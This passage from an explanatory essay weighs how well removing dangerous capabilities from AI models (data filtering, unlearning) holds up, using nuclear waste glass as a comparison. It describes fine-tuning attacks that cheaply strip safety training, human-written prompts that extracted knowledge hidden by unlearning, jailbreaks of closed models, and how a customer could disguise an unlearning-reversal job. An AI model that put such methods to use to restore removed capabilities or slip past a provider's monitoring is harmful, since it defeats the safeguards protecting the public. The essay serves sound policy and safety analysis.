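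How much general ability a model loses depends heavily on the method. TAR badly damaged models' performance on unrelated subjects, but O'Brien and colleagues saw no such loss from filtering when they tested their models on 53 subjects outside the filtered area. Running the filter took less than 1 per cent of the training computation. They warn that discarding so many documents might affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. Limiting how much ability the model may lose keeps it useful when the filtered subject has clear boundaries, but there may be no acceptable limit for cybersecurity.

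The abilities that make a general model useful can also help attackers rebuild missing knowledge, a problem that glass makers don't face. These abilities include learning from a few examples, following a long document and reasoning from one fact to another.

Filtering seems to work only for some kinds of behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without specific knowledge. Waste glass is therefore a reasonable comparison for a body of facts about viruses, but a poor one for general tendencies.

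### Nobody has dug up an old model

Researchers have checked their corrosion models against Roman glass that spent 1,800 years in the sea, and volcanic glass gives them a much longer record. This evidence is biased, because glass that dissolved completely left nothing to find. But AI researchers have no comparably long record. The Deep Ignorance models, for example, date only from August 2025.

The closest thing to an older record may be research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. Siddiqui and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Athalye and colleagues whose title describes one kind of defence as giving "a false sense of security". This history can't provide a recovery rate for language models, but it is a good reason to distrust a defence that only its inventors have attacked.

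Waste glass has to last 10,000 years, but a stripped model's protection matters only until somebody publishes an equally capable model with nothing removed, which could happen within a year or two. Two years of public attacks might therefore test the protection for as long as it is needed. The lack of a long track record would matter more if every developer of open models removed the same subject, because the protection would then have to last much longer.

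### Private weights have other barriers

Open weights have no outer barriers, but a company that keeps its weights private still has filters, monitoring and the power to cut users off. For that company, removing a capability is one layer of protection among several, which is much closer to the role of glass in a repository.

The company's barriers do fail. *Beyond the Binary* notes that users can jailbreak even heavily protected closed models. Many companies also let customers fine-tune closed models through an online service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper argues that restricting open weights therefore leaves "the more fundamental vulnerability untouched".

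*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites similar experiments but concludes that the problem is "far cheaper and irreversible when weights are public". The claim about cost looks doubtful, since one of its own examples, an attack on a large open Llama model, cost up to $200 in computing. The claim about irreversibility is much stronger, because a company can delete a customer's altered model and change its rules the next day. All of these experiments concerned refusals, so they show little about how easily a customer could restore knowledge that a developer had removed.

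Making a capability take more training to recover gives more protection on a company's own fine-tuning service than after an open release, because the company sees the training data and decides how much training to allow. A customer could hide the few dozen training steps that undo unlearning in a small, ordinary-looking job. Hundreds of millions of tokens about biological threats would be much harder to hide, so a capability that takes that much text to restore would be fairly well protected on the service.

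Whether the knowledge is hidden or absent still matters when customers can only type questions. Deeb and Roger report that RMU, which mostly hides knowledge, withstood many automated attempts to extract that knowledge but failed against prompts written by people. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that if a model resists many kinds of tampering, a company could argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, instead of relying entirely on filters to catch every bad request. They also suggest that, because a filtered model can still work from documents, a company could give approved vaccine researchers a restricted database and offer the same model to the public without it.

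A company can weaken the barriers around its closed models by releasing a similar open model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to study open weights to find flaws in related closed models, which would be harder to search directly because they are monitored.

Theft removes all the outer barriers at once, because the thief gets the same file that an open release would provide. Anyone able to steal the weights of a leading model probably has plenty of skill and money, so a recovery cost of a few thousand dollars would hardly matter. It would matter more if the thief then leaked the stripped model to people with fewer resources. For private weights, a modest recovery cost therefore helps against dishonest customers but does almost nothing against a government that steals the file.

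### Deterrence or false assurance?

Siddiqui and colleagues disagree with critics who think removing capabilities is futile. They argue that making capabilities harder to recover is worthwhile even if somebody with unlimited resources could still recover them, because most realistic attackers have limited resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* partly supports them, saying that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open models, but that highly motivated attackers are a concern. Nobody seems to have measured how many people a given level of difficulty would stop.

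The opposite worry is that a weak safeguard makes a dangerous release look safe. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard for protein models, and developers may also have to control access to the models or the data. O'Brien and colleagues say even the 10,000 steps their models withstood are not many in absolute terms. The skill required to undo a safeguard is probably falling too, as software agents take over more programming. SemiAnalysis expected one of these agents, Claude Code, to account for over 20 per cent of daily code commits by the end of 2026.

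Which view is right depends mostly on what the developer would have done without the safeguard. Suppose the chance of serious misuse is 4 per cent if a company publishes an ordinary model, 3 per cent if it publishes a stripped one, and 0.5 per cent if it keeps the weights private. If the company was going to publish anyway, stripping the model lowers the risk by one percentage point. If it would have kept the weights private but publishes because it trusts the safeguard, the risk rises by 2.5 points.

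Many companies will publish model weights anyway, and few governments are stopping them. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. For those releases, making a dangerous capability even modestly expensive to recover is worthwhile, provided the model stays nearly as useful. It would stop some people acting alone from misusing the model, at least until somebody shares a restored copy. But when a company says it can publish a model only because it has removed a dangerous capability, its argument is very weak if recovering that capability costs $80, or even several thousand dollars.
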